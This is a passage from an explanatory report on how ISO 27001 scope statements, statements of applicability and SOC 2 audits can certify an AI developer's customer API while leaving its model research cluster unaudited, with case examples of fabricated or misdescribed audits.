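| This version issued | July 2, 2026 | May 15, 2024 | October 2, 2025 | October 20, 2025 |
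| Expiry date | November 29, 2027 | June 17, 2026 | November 3, 2028 | February 24, 2027 |
| Statement of applicability | Version 3.0, May 27, 2026 | Version 2024.01 | Version 1.0, June 25, 2025 | Version 1.3, April 23, 2025 |
| Sites | One "virtual site" | Six pages of locations | One virtual headquarters | Five offices |

A list of sites can help a reader who knows where a company's laboratory is judge whether the certificate covers it. OneTrust's certificate lists the functions of each office, such as system development in Atlanta and Bengaluru and sales operations in Madrid. If OneTrust had a laboratory in a city that wasn't listed, the omission would strongly suggest that the laboratory was out of scope. A listed address is weaker evidence that a laboratory is in scope, because the company may also do work in that building that falls outside the ISMS.

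Readers can't even look for a particular laboratory on IBM's certificate, because its only address is the virtual site in Armonk, New York. Bluescape's certificate likewise lists only its virtual headquarters in Chicago. Such entries make sense for companies whose staff work remotely, but readers then have to rely more on the scope statement. Other certificates put the sites on a separate sheet. TÜV SÜD's certificate for the digital platforms of the German standards institute DIN refers readers to an enclosure for the sites (TÜV SÜD, 2025). If a company with such a certificate posted only the first page, the public would not see which sites it covered.

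The dates help a reader tell whether a copy is current. A certification body can issue a new version partway through a three-year cycle, as Bureau Veritas did for IBM in July 2026, and an older copy may have a different scope statement. IBM's certificate also shows a short gap between cycles. The previous cycle ended on November 29, 2024, and the current one began on December 6. The recertification audit took place on November 13, so Bureau Veritas may have needed the extra week to reach its decision.

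The certificate cites a version of the statement of applicability, which ties it to one list of controls. A customer shown a different version knows to ask what has changed. The certificates for Microsoft, Bluescape and OneTrust also carry a warning from Schellman that its audits are not designed to detect or prevent crime or other acts that could lead to a breach. An auditor examining a certified laboratory would therefore not have been looking for an employee secretly copying a model.

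Certificates rarely list exclusions. Those for IBM, Bluescape and OneTrust list none. Microsoft's comes closest, with a dash beside each service that was out of scope in one of the two clouds. DEWR asks companies to state their exclusions in the internal scope document, which the public does not normally see. Readers can also easily confuse an exclusion from the scope with one in the statement of applicability. If Fennel leaves its laboratory out of the scope, the ISMS does not apply there at all, whereas leaving a control out of the statement of applicability means Fennel has decided that the control is unnecessary within the ISMS.

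### How common narrow scopes are

Researchers have published little on how many certificates cover only part of a company. Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, writes that organizations often certify a specific part, such as the IT department or only the data center, whereas certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 often apply to the entire organization. Mirtsch's survey of German organizations did not measure how common partial certification is. Of the 180 organizations that gave usable responses, 53 had adopted ISO 27001, and only 20 of those had a certificate. The survey asked adopters to rate how difficult it was to define the scope, from 1 to 5. Certified and uncertified adopters both gave an average rating of 2.3, well below their ratings for the time the work took. This suggests that companies do not find it very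 hard to define the scope, although only 36 organizations answered the question.

In April and May 2025, Özmen and colleagues searched the websites of 97 very large Finnish firms in information and communication technology and found that 35 had ISO 27001 certification. Only 18 of the 35 had published the certificate. They recorded the scopes and dates of the published certificates, but their article has no breakdown of the scopes. For the other 17 firms, an outsider had to rely on press releases and annual reports, in which a company can mention its certification without quoting the scope statement.

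ISO's annual survey is far larger but counts only certificates and sites. GlobalSTD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists 96,709 ISO 27001 certificates and 179,877 sites, or about 1.9 sites per certificate. The ratio has hardly changed since 2018, when Mirtsch reports 31,910 certificates and 59,934 sites. The 2024 total is much lower than the 500,000 organizations Humphries mentioned, probably in part because the survey includes only valid certificates from certification bodies with recognized accreditation. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, describes the newest edition, which again reports certificates and sites.

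Neither number is a good measure of scope. The survey defines a site as a permanent location where an organization carries out work or a service, so a site counts whether the ISMS covers the whole building or only one team in it. The low average may also reflect the many certified companies that have only one or two offices. Of the four certificates above, IBM's lists a single address and covers research worldwide, while OneTrust's lists five offices but covers a much narrower set of activities.

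A better count would have to use the scope statements themselves. Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, notes that certification bodies make these available and that BSI and Schellman have searchable directories. It compared the scope statements on the certificates of a sample of large American law firms. A researcher could do the same for technology companies and count how many scope statements mention research, development or internal IT.

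## How the statement of applicability includes and excludes controls

Once a company has set the scope of its ISMS, it decides which controls to apply within that scope and records those decisions in the statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificates for IBM and Microsoft. ISO/IEC 27001 prescribes a procedure for choosing controls, in clause 6.1.3, rather than a fixed set of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023), India's edition of the standard, reproduces that procedure word for word.

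Tansy AI, a hypothetical developer, sells access to its language models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model and receive answers. It trains and studies new models on a research cluster. Its ISMS covers only the development, operation and support of the customer API.

### From risks to controls

Tansy starts with a risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. It sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept, and looks for ways information in the ISMS's scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose it finds that an engineer could read customers' requests out of curiosity or copy a released model from the API's servers. Tansy names an owner for each risk, estimates how harmful and how likely the event would be, and compares the result with its criteria. The method must give consistent results when Tansy repeats it, but Tansy chooses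 the method and how much risk to accept.

Under clause 6.1.3, Tansy then decides how to treat each risk. The final draft of the standard's first edition, ISO/IEC (2005), listed four options: apply controls, knowingly accept the risk, avoid it, or transfer it to another party, such as an insurer. The current clause doesn't list options and requires only that the company choose appropriately, taking the risk assessment into account. Tansy might avoid the first risk by not storing customers' requests, and reduce the second with controls. A company with a higher threshold could accept the second risk. Two companies with the same risk can therefore have different controls and both conform to the standard.

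Next, Tansy determines all the controls it needs to carry out these treatments. It can design them itself or take them from any source. It then compares its controls with Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary one.

Some guidance starts with Annex A instead. *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability*, a guide by Barker, a consultant and lead auditor, tells companies to copy every control into a spreadsheet and record whether it applies. This can produce the same result if the company has assessed its risks first, as the guide also advises. But SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)*, a commentary on the clause, warns that a company can't adopt a generic set of controls just because someone recommended them, even if they are in Annex A.

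Tansy then writes the statement of applicability and a risk treatment plan. Finally, the risk owners must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

### The 93 controls of Annex A

Annex A groups its controls into four themes.

| Theme | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational | 37 | Rules on access, agreements with suppliers, response to incidents |
| People | 8 | Background checks, security training, disciplinary process |
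| Physical | 14 | Entry to secure areas, protection of cables, disposal of equipment |
| Technological | 34 | Logging, backups, encryption |

Annex A of the 2013 edition had 114 controls. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the 2022 edition merged 56 of them into 24 and added 11 new ones. ISO and IEC also stopped calling the list "comprehensive". SecAware had complained that this word contradicted a note a few lines later, which said the list was not exhaustive. Annex A is now a list of "possible" controls, as the marked-up comparison in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) shows.

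Most of the controls are only a sentence long and leave the details to the company. Control 8.15, for example, requires a company to produce, store, protect and analyze logs of activities, faults and other relevant events. It doesn't specify which activities are relevant or how long to keep the logs. Tansy could log every request an employee sends to a model, or only the times employees log in to a server, and argue either way that it had implemented the control. Its auditor would judge whether the logs were adequate for the risks Tansy had identified.

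None of the 93 controls mentions AI, although several apply to "information and other associated assets", which can include a model. A company may add its own controls. XiltriX's *Statement of Applicability* (2025) begins with a custom control on climate resilience, which the company added after a 2024 amendment required organizations to consider whether climate change was relevant to them. An AI developer could add a limit on how fast anyone can copy a model out of a data center.

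### What the statement must contain

Clause 6.1.3 d) requires four things:

- the controls that the company considers necessary, whether or not they come from Annex A
- the justification for including them
- whether the company has implemented each one
- the justification for excluding any Annex A control

The standard uses "necessary", but many published statements have a column headed "applicable". DEWR's *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001* (2022) defines applicable controls as those that the company determines it should select and implement. A control marked "applicable" is therefore one the company has decided to implement, and it may not exist yet.

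For example, Tansy might decide that it needs logs of what engineers do on the API's servers, but not expect to finish the logging system until March. Its statement would list control 8.15 as applicable but not implemented, and its risk treatment plan would include the remaining work. SecAware points out that clause 6.1.3 doesn't require necessary controls to be fully in place. Clause 8.3 does require Tansy to carry out its plan, so it can't postpone the logs indefinitely, but the standard sets no deadline and no maximum number of unfinished controls. A certification body would probably hesitate to certify Tansy if many controls were unfinished, because in the stage 2 audit it has to judge whether the management system works.

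A company can meet the other requirements very briefly. SecAware quotes a draft of ISO/IEC 27005, the companion standard on risk, that lets a company justify all the included controls at once by stating that the risk assessment identified them as necessary. The draft also lets the company report their status in a single sentence, such as "All the controls have been implemented".

A company has to think harder about excluding controls than including them, at least for those in Annex A, because it must explain why it doesn't need the ones it leaves out. But it doesn't have to adopt any particular one. The *ISO/IEC 27001 Mapping guide*, which the British standards body BSI wrote for the 2013 edition, notes that these controls become requirements only if the company lists them as applicable in its statement.

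### Leaving out a control and leaving out a system

If Tansy decides not to keep logs on the API's servers, it must give a written justification for excluding control 8.15. It doesn't have to give one for leaving its entire research cluster out of the ISMS, because clause 4.3 requires it to document the scope but not to justify what it left out. *ISO 27001 controls (SOA)*, a 2020 answer by the consultancy Advisera to a reader's question, confirms this interpretation.

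ISO 27001 used to require a company to explain why it left something, such as a laboratory, out of its scope, but it no longer does. Under the final draft of the 2005 edition, a company had to define its scope with details of, and "justification for", any exclusions. BSI's guide matches that clause to clause 4.3 of the 2013 edition, which contains no such requirement. The 2022 edition didn't restore it, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2024) changed only the clauses on issues and interested parties. The requirement may have disappeared because ISO now uses common wording across its management system standards.

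The two omissions also have different consequences. If Tansy excludes logging, its risk assessment still includes the risk that an engineer copies a released model without leaving a trace. A risk owner has to accept the remaining risk, and an auditor can compare it with the reason for the exclusion. But clause 6.1.2 limits the risk assessment to information within the scope. If the cluster is outside the scope, Tansy doesn't have to assess the risk that someone steals an unreleased model stored only there. No risk owner has to accept that risk, and Tansy doesn't have to address it in the statement of applicability. The scope statement can therefore exclude more, because one sentence in it can exempt a system from all 93 controls.

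Tansy's freedom still has limits. Advisera adds that an exclusion must not conflict with the requirements of interested parties or with the issues relevant to the ISMS. According to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, an article from a professional body for quality managers, considering the boundary during audits remains important under the revised rules for bodies that certify ISMSs. An auditor could therefore ask Tansy why the cluster is out of scope. Tansy would need a sensible answer, but clause 4.3 doesn't require it to put that answer in a document that a customer could later request.

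An excluded system can still appear in the risk assessment as a threat to an included one, like the laboratory computer that held Fennel's database password. If researchers can log in to the API's servers from the cluster, Tansy should assess that route, but only for the risk to information within the scope.

### A statement for an invented AI developer

Eight Annex A controls directly concern what insiders can do. In the table below, Tansy has implemented all eight for its customer API and none for its research cluster.

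| Annex A control | Entry in Tansy's statement | Customer API | Research cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Applicable, implemented | The engineer who writes a change can't approve it | One researcher can change the training code, run it and copy the resulting model |
| 5.15 Access control | Applicable, implemented | Written rules specify which roles may reach customers' data and released models | No rules exist, and any researcher can open any model |
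| 5.18 Access rights | Applicable, implemented | A manager approves each account, and the team reviews all accounts every quarter | Accounts stay open when people change teams |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Applicable, implemented | Six administrators have special rights, which expire after four hours | Most researchers have permanent administrator rights |
| 8.4 Access to source code | Applicable, implemented | Only the API team can change the API's code | Every researcher can read and change all the training code |
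| 8.15 Logging | Applicable, implemented | Tansy logs every employee's request to a model | Nobody can find out who used an unreleased model |
| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Applicable, implemented | Unusually large downloads set off an alarm | A researcher could copy a model to a private disk unnoticed |
| 8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments | Applicable, implemented | Engineers test new versions on separate machines without customers' data | Experiments and major training runs share the same machines and storage |

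The statement would contain only the first two columns and Tansy's reasons for including the controls. Every entry would be true, because the statement describes an ISMS that covers only the API. An auditor could test all eight controls, find no fault and have no reason to open an account on the cluster. A customer who read the statement without the scope might believe that Tansy logs its employees' use of all its models.

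The entry for 8.31 is the easiest to challenge. Tansy's scope includes the development of the API, and the cluster produces the models that the API offers to customers. An auditor could argue that the cluster is therefore a development environment that Tansy has to secure. Tansy could answer that its API team develops only the software around the models, and that the research group is a separate part of the company that delivers finished files. The wording of the control doesn't settle this, so the outcome would depend on how Tansy's scope document describes development and the interface with the research group.

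This example is deliberately extreme. A real developer would probably use some of the same controls throughout the company, and might guard its research cluster more closely than its API because unreleased models are so valuable. But the eight entries would be the same in that case, so they are not evidence for or against the cluster's security.

A company can make its statement easier to interpret by giving the scope of its ISMS before the controls. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) does this. Its scope covers the company's own corporate information and customers' information in activities such as the development, hosting and support of its online products. DEWR suggests that a company whose controls apply to several sites or systems could record the status of each control separately for each one. Tansy still wouldn't have to list its cluster, but a reader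 who saw the names of the covered systems would be more likely to notice that the cluster was missing.

Some column headings make it easier to confuse the controls a company applies with the systems its ISMS covers. Revenera's *Statement of Applicability* (2026) sorts controls into "In Scope" and "Out of Scope", and XiltriX's statement has an "In scope" column. In both, "in scope" means that the company applies the control. If Tansy used these headings, its statement would mark logging, access rights and all the other controls in the table as "in scope", even though the ISMS would still not cover the research cluster.

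### Common and disputed exclusions

Companies can exclude many controls, but some exclude hardly any. The security company Sophos' *Statement of Applicability* (2024) lists 92 of the 93 Annex A controls as applicable. It excludes only 8.30, on outsourced development, because Sophos doesn't outsource development. Barker writes that it is rare for a control not to apply, even though a company could in principle get a certificate with very few of them.

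Companies usually exclude controls that don't apply to their kind of business. For example, Barker says that a company that writes no software doesn't need the controls on software development, and that many of the physical controls would not apply to a fully remote company. Barker also recommends entering the excluded controls in the company's risk register and formally accepting the risk. This goes further than clause 6.1.3, which requires companies to justify exclusions but not to make a separate entry for each excluded control.

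The remote company's exclusion is debatable if it rents servers, because its customers' data still sits on machines in a building, even if the company has no office. Talkative, a software company, says that Amazon Web Services provides its physical and environmental security under Amazon's own ISO 27001 certificate. This is more informative than a bare "not applicable" because it tells customers which company guards the machines, so they can check whether Amazon's certificate covers the right data centers. Talkative says its full statement maps each of the 93 controls to its implementation, but it shares that statement only with people who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

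A company might also want to exclude a control because the control covers something outside the ISMS. A reader asked Advisera about a company that wanted to exclude the development policy control because it did no development within its scope. Advisera replied that the company could give this reason, but the auditor would then have to go back to the scope document. It recommended the simpler explanation that no relevant risk or legal requirement called for the control.

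That may be convenient for the auditor, but it makes the statement less useful to a customer. Suppose Tansy narrowed its scope to the operation of the API and excluded the controls on software development. If it gave the reason as "development is outside the ISMS", a customer would know that the ISMS didn't cover that work. But a customer who read "no relevant risks" instead might conclude that Tansy had examined its development work and found it safe, though the risk assessment never covered it.

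Advisera also accepts a decision by top management as a reason for excluding a control. Such a decision alone is hard to reconcile with clause 6.1.3, which requires the company to determine all the controls that its chosen risk treatments need. Managers can accept a risk if it meets the company's criteria, which may make a control unnecessary. The reason for excluding the control is then that they accepted the risk, and they should be able to show the auditor which risk it was.

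An exclusion doesn't always mean that protection is missing. SecAware quotes ISO/IEC 27007, a guide to auditing an ISMS, which describes companies that exclude an Annex A control because they have replaced it with their own variation. Tansy might exclude 8.4 if it had a stricter rule that covered both source code and the files that contain its released models. The statement would list 8.4 as excluded and the stricter rule as an additional control, so someone who only counted the exclusions would think Tansy had less protection than it does.

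### How auditors treat weak reasons

Reasons for including controls are often formulaic. Sophos gives "Business Requirements (Policy/Procedures)" for 86 of its 92 applicable controls and "Legal/Regulatory Requirements" for the other six. Its legend has a code for the results of a risk assessment, but none of the 93 entries uses it. The excluded control has a reason for inclusion beside its reason for exclusion, which suggests that someone filled in the column all at once. Thomas' *Statement of Applicability* (2025) also gives a general reason, that the control is needed "to mitigate inherent risk to control objectives".

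Auditors have little ground to object to such formulas if the risk assessment behind them is sound. According to SecAware, ISO/IEC 27003, a guide to implementing the standard, says that a reference to the risk assessment and the treatment plan should be sufficient. The draft of ISO/IEC 27005 went further and allowed a company to give the same reason for every control, but the company could include only controls that its risk assessment had identified.

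A template can hide a company's failure to do that work. High Table's *Statement of Applicability*, a template from the website that hosts Barker's guide, marks every Annex A control "Applicable" in advance. It also fills in the reasons, giving business, risk and law, but not contracts, for almost every control in the 2022 list. The table of controls has no column for whether the company has implemented each one, although the standard requires that information. A company could correct all of this after assessing its own risks. If it didn't, its statement would look complete, but readers would learn nothing about the company from it.

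Barker is much stricter about exclusions and warns that excluding a control without a valid reason will "immediately trigger a major non-conformity". If so, the certification body couldn't issue the certificate until the company had fixed the problem. Clause 6.1.3 requires a justification, so an auditor would have grounds to object to a blank entry. But the standard doesn't define how good the reason has to be, so an auditor might treat one weak explanation among 93 entries as a minor problem. As a consultant who advises companies on how to pass audits, Barker also has good reason to be cautious.

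An auditor can test a company's reason for excluding a control by comparing it with the company's other documents. According to CQI, auditors still have to consider how the risk decision, the risk treatment plan and the statement of applicability relate to each other. If Tansy excluded monitoring because it saw "no relevant risks", but its risk assessment listed the theft of a released model by an employee, the auditor could point to the contradiction. The auditor couldn't do this for the research cluster, because Tansy's risk assessment would have no entry for it.

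Auditors also use the statement to decide what to inspect. According to SecAware, they check that a sample of the controls the company has marked as applicable and fully implemented actually operate. DEWR tells companies to expect the auditor to walk around and check whether they have implemented the controls as described. A company that marks a doubtful control as applicable avoids defending an exclusion, but it may have to show the auditor that the control works.

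## Who can overrule a company's choice of scope

An auditor could challenge Tansy for leaving its research cluster out of scope only if the omission broke a rule. Accountants and certification bodies have many rules requiring companies to describe their scope honestly, but few about how large the scope must be. Some governments and industries set a minimum scope.

### What a SOC 2 auditor can refuse

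If Tansy asks an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report on its customer API alone, the firm can decline. Linford & Co, an accounting firm, lists the conditions an auditor must check first under AT-C section 105, the AICPA standard for all attestation engagements (jobs in which an accountant reports on something another party is responsible for). The auditor must be independent of the client, and management must accept responsibility for the system description. The subject matter must be appropriate, and the criteria must be suitable and available to readers. The auditor must also expect to get the evidence it needs. A firm may also decline because, for example, it doubts the managers' integrity or lacks expertise in the client's technology.

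The condition that subject matter be "appropriate" does not rule out a very small system. Unified Compliance's *Include agreement to the audit scope and audit terms*, a database entry that excerpts the standards, explains that subject matter is appropriate if the auditor can identify it, evaluate it consistently against the criteria and gather enough evidence about it. Tansy's API passes all three tests, and would pass them even if the cluster held far more dangerous models, because no test compares the chosen system with the systems left out.

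Auditors of SOC 1 reports, which concern customers' financial reporting, have stronger grounds for refusing work with a narrow scope. Under AT-C section 320, they may accept the work only if the scope won't be "so limited" that the report is unlikely to be useful to customers and their auditors. That section doesn't govern SOC 2, though an early edition of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide told auditors to consider the scope of the system before accepting. Guidance in ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work, suggests that when a client wants a report on only one part of a subject, the auditor consider whether the client is leaving out more significant activities with worse results.

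Even a strict usefulness test might not bring the cluster into scope. Tansy's customers want to know what happens to the requests they send, so a report on the API is useful to them. The people who would find it inadequate are mostly outsiders worried about unreleased models, and the auditor doesn't write the report for them.

Once the work has begun, the auditor must judge whether the system description is misleading. According to Unified Compliance's *Determine the accurateness of the audit assertion's in scope system description*, the AICPA's guide warns against boasts that nobody can test, such as "world's best", and against claims about controls that don't exist. It also warns against omitting or distorting material information that might affect readers' decisions. The guide's example of an omission is a company that fails to describe significant processing at another location, but in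 that example the company had already put the location in scope.

If Tansy claimed in its description that it logs every employee's request to every model, the auditor would have to object, because Tansy does this only for requests through the API. Tansy would then have to correct the sentence or accept a modified opinion. But if Tansy described only "the Tansy customer API" and made no wider claims, the description could be accurate without mentioning the cluster, because the criteria in DC section 200 concern the system the company has chosen.

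Tansy's contracts could give the auditor a better argument. The guide suggests that auditors read contracts and service level agreements to check the description. Suppose Tansy has promised its customers that only named engineers can open the private models it trains for them, and it keeps those models on the cluster. The auditor could object that the description leaves out part of the system that Tansy relies on to keep its promise. The argument would be weaker if Tansy had made the promise to only one customer. Sensiba notes that SOC 2 reports usually exclude highly customized or client-specific services, because companies write the reports for a broad audience.

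Accountants use "scope limitation" to mean that the auditor can't get enough evidence about something inside the boundary, which is different from a narrow scope. If Tansy included the API's login servers and then refused to hand over their logs, the auditor might have to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. The auditor should also withdraw, where the law allows it, if management won't sign the written assertion. Tansy can avoid a scope limitation by leaving a system outside the boundary from the start.

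### The attestation changes proposed in 2026

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions to these standards on February 26, 2026, and matching amendments to related standards on March 25. The project is separate from the October proposal to replace the trust services criteria. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, the sections that the February draft would revise include section 105, which sets conditions for accepting work, and section 205, which has the rule on misleading descriptions.

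The main changes for SOC 2 are about evidence and risk. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that the board wants the rules on evidence to be closer to those for financial audits. Auditors would also have to assess risks more thoroughly, including the risks of fraud and of breaking laws that affect the subject matter. Tansy's auditor might have to do more to confirm that a list of API accounts was complete before sampling from it. That would make the report on the API more reliable, but the auditor would still have no reason to ask for a list of accounts on the cluster.

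In the draft, the board proposed changing the wording on when an auditor can withdraw from "when possible under applicable law or regulation" to "when practicable". The US Government Accountability Office preferred the older wording and objected in a letter of June 30 that the new phrase could cause confusion about when government auditors may withdraw (GAO 2026). The change would probably matter little for a private firm that audits a company like Tansy.

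Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the board received 23 responses and was discussing them in August. WICPA's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants, gives 2027 as the expected year of adoption. The revisions would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. None of the changes described in these accounts would let an auditor add a system that management had left out.

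### What a certification body must check

An ISO 27001 auditor has more explicit duties on scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the auditor to judge the scope in the audit report and forbids misleading or ambiguous statements of scope on the certificate. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for bodies that certify an ISMS. CQI writes that its 2024 edition left the requirements for conducting audits largely unchanged.

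Under those requirements, the certification body must confirm that the client has met clause 4.3. It must check that the risk assessment reflects the client's activities and extends to the boundary of the scope, and that the statement of applicability matches. It must also check that the ISMS and the risk assessment cover interfaces with services or activities that are only partly in scope. The standard's examples include a database or other IT system that the client shares with another organization.

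If Tansy's risk assessment ignored the researchers' route from the cluster to the API's servers, the auditor could record a nonconformity. Tansy could then assess and protect the route, or cut the connection, without bringing the cluster into the ISMS.

The auditor could also object to the certificate's wording. If Tansy wanted it to cover "the development and operation of AI models", the certification body should refuse, because Tansy develops its models on a cluster outside the ISMS. Tansy would then have to either bring the cluster into the ISMS or narrow the wording to the software of the customer API. If the certification body declines the application altogether, Tansy can apply to another.

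A certification body's power continues after it issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to stop clients from implying that a certificate covers activities outside its scope. If Tansy cited its certificate in a blog post about how it guards unreleased models, a reader could complain to the certification body, which could tell Tansy to correct the post and could suspend the certificate if Tansy refused. Schellman promises in its *ISO Business Policy* to investigate complaints against clients and to show suspensions in its public directory. But it doesn't publish the complaints unless a court requires it, so outsiders can't easily find out how often people complain about scope or how often those complaints succeed.

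Accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies. Schellman, for example, has accreditation for ISO 27001 from bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, describes part of this supervision in *New version information security management systems ISO/IEC 27006*. A certification body that wanted accreditation under the 2024 edition had to submit an internal audit report, an analysis of what had changed, a plan of action and proof that it had trained its auditors.

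All of those documents concern the certification body's own procedures. Accreditation bodies also inspect client files and watch some audits, so they may come across a poor decision on scope. They can demand a correction, and in serious cases suspend or withdraw the certification body's accreditation, but they don't approve each client's scope. According to the reference site ISO27001security, accreditation gives assurance that certificates are "valid and meaningful", but Tansy's certificate could meet that description and still apply only to the API.

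### Auditors who depend on their clients

All of these duties fall on firms that the audited company chooses and pays. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the security executive Zeltser argues that companies have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes from the scope and to time the audit period to avoid known problems. Auditors who work fast and keep clients happy win repeat business. If an auditor insisted on examining the research cluster, Tansy would face a larger bill, more work and a greater chance of a bad result, and it could hire someone else the next year.

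Software vendors have added to the pressure. Dozens of them now sell tools that collect audit evidence, and some also refer their customers to accountants. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says that any five template reports from the same firm are identical apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other accountants in the article work for competitors of the cheap firms, but the AICPA shares their concern. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an arrangement with a vendor can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's ability to set scope and timing. If safeguards can't remove a serious threat, the auditor should give up the engagement or the arrangement. "Scope" here appears to mean how much work the auditor does on the system, since management still chooses which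 system is audited.

Three institutions oversee the firms that issue SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. State boards of accountancy license CPAs and can revoke those licenses, which would end a firm's SOC 2 business. Accreditation bodies can likewise grant or withdraw the accreditation that certification bodies need to issue accredited certificates. Under the AICPA's peer review program, accountants from other firms regularly inspect a CPA firm's work.

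The AICPA tightened peer review of SOC 2 work in 2026. It now advises reviewers that checking one engagement is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several engagements, often about five, with one another and with earlier reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work fails to meet professional standards, and the firm may have to revise its quality system or let an outsider review its completed engagements. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early and help them choose which engagements to check.

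This should make it riskier to sign a boilerplate report, but it does much less to discourage a narrow scope. A reviewer of the file on Tansy's API might find a careful risk assessment, sensible samples and an accurate description. The work would rightly pass, because the auditor did what the standards require. An auditor therefore has professional reasons to resist a false description, but mostly commercial reasons to accept a narrow scope.

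The separate certification decision gives the ISO scheme some extra protection. Schellman also has an independent committee that oversees its impartiality. Linford & Co's article on ISO/IEC 27006 calls preventing conflicts of interest one of the standard's key objectives. Still, certification bodies depend on their clients' fees, and accreditation bodies charge the certification bodies.

Nobody has measured the net effect of these forces well. A panel of academics and practitioners noted that academic research on SOC 2 was rare, and listed "fake reports" as a subject worth studying (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services*, 2025). Zeltser knows of no firm that has faced discipline for a lax SOC 2 examination. The AICPA's new measures suggest that it doesn't think lax examinations are rare, although rarity could explain why Zeltser knows of no such case.

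### Fabricated reports and misdescribed systems

The largest recent accusation is against Delve, a startup that sold compliance software. On March 19, 2026, a group of anonymous former customers, writing as DeepDelver, published *Delve*, an account based on a leaked spreadsheet. They accused the company of writing auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and of relying on audit firms that rubber-stamped them. The group also claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the allegations extend to ISO 27001.

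Delve denies the claims and described its materials as standard templates. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, it blamed a targeted cyberattack and said it had "never signed an audit report". Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog, treated the dispute as unresolved. If the allegations are true, the scope sections of those reports are worth very little, because hundreds of different companies can't all have nearly the same system.

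Regulators have punished fabricated financial audits. On May 3, 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with running a "sham audit mill". The SEC found that staff had copied papers from earlier audits and changed the dates, and that the firm had recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner paid $14 million in total, and the SEC permanently barred them from practicing before it. The SEC had authority because the firm's clients filed accounts with it, but a privately held AI developer doesn't normally file its SOC 2 report with anyone.

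The clearest case of a misdescribed scope involves Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defense research for the Pentagon. The Pentagon required contractors to score their own security. According to the US Department of Justice, the university submitted a score of 98 for its whole campus in December 2020, although it had no campus-wide IT system. The government alleged that the score described a "fictitious" environment and that the lab had no antivirus software until December 2021. Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 in a settlement announced on September 30, 2025, with no finding of liability. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team had brought the case.

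In May 2025 the defense company Raytheon and the firm that had bought its cybersecurity business agreed to pay $8.4 million over similar claims. The Justice Department alleged that Raytheon had failed to secure an internal development system that it used for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. This settlement also included no finding of liability. The security rules applied wherever Raytheon handled certain government information, including on internal systems.

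A regulator can also set the scope of future audits. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that they first got in through the network of a franchised hotel, which was connected to Wyndham's own. In a December 2015 settlement, Wyndham agreed to yearly audits of how it protects payment cards. The auditor also had to certify that Wyndham treated its franchisees' networks as "untrusted". The order required the auditor to examine the connection between Wyndham's systems and its franchisees'. An intruder could use the same kind of connection to get from Fennel's laboratory to its customer database.

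In the two defense cases, the government had a contract and a rule about which information the contractor had to protect. Neither case involved an ordinary SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate with an accurately described but narrow scope. A regulator objecting to Tansy's scope would first have to show that Tansy had misled someone or had been obligated to provide someone with a wider audit.

### Schemes in which a rule sets the scope

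Some schemes create that obligation by naming something valuable and requiring an audit of every system that touches it. The company still draws up the list of systems, but the assessor can check it against the rule.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets the scope for businesses that take card payments, and banks and card companies enforce it through contracts. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, systems with unrestricted connections to them, and any other system, person or process that could affect the security of that data. Companies must confirm their scope at least once a year. A company that relies on a network barrier to keep some systems out of scope must test the barrier at least as often.

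US defense contractors follow the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began to phase into contracts in November 2025. Its second level protects controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The scope includes systems that handle this information and systems that protect them, such as a login service. It also includes computers that could handle the information but aren't supposed to, though the assessor normally examines these less closely. To leave a system out, the contractor must separate it from the information and be ready to justify why it can't process any. Clause 4.3 of ISO 27001 doesn't require this justification.

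FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government agencies, introduced a minimum assessment scope in 2025. A provider must include everything likely to handle its federal customers' data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

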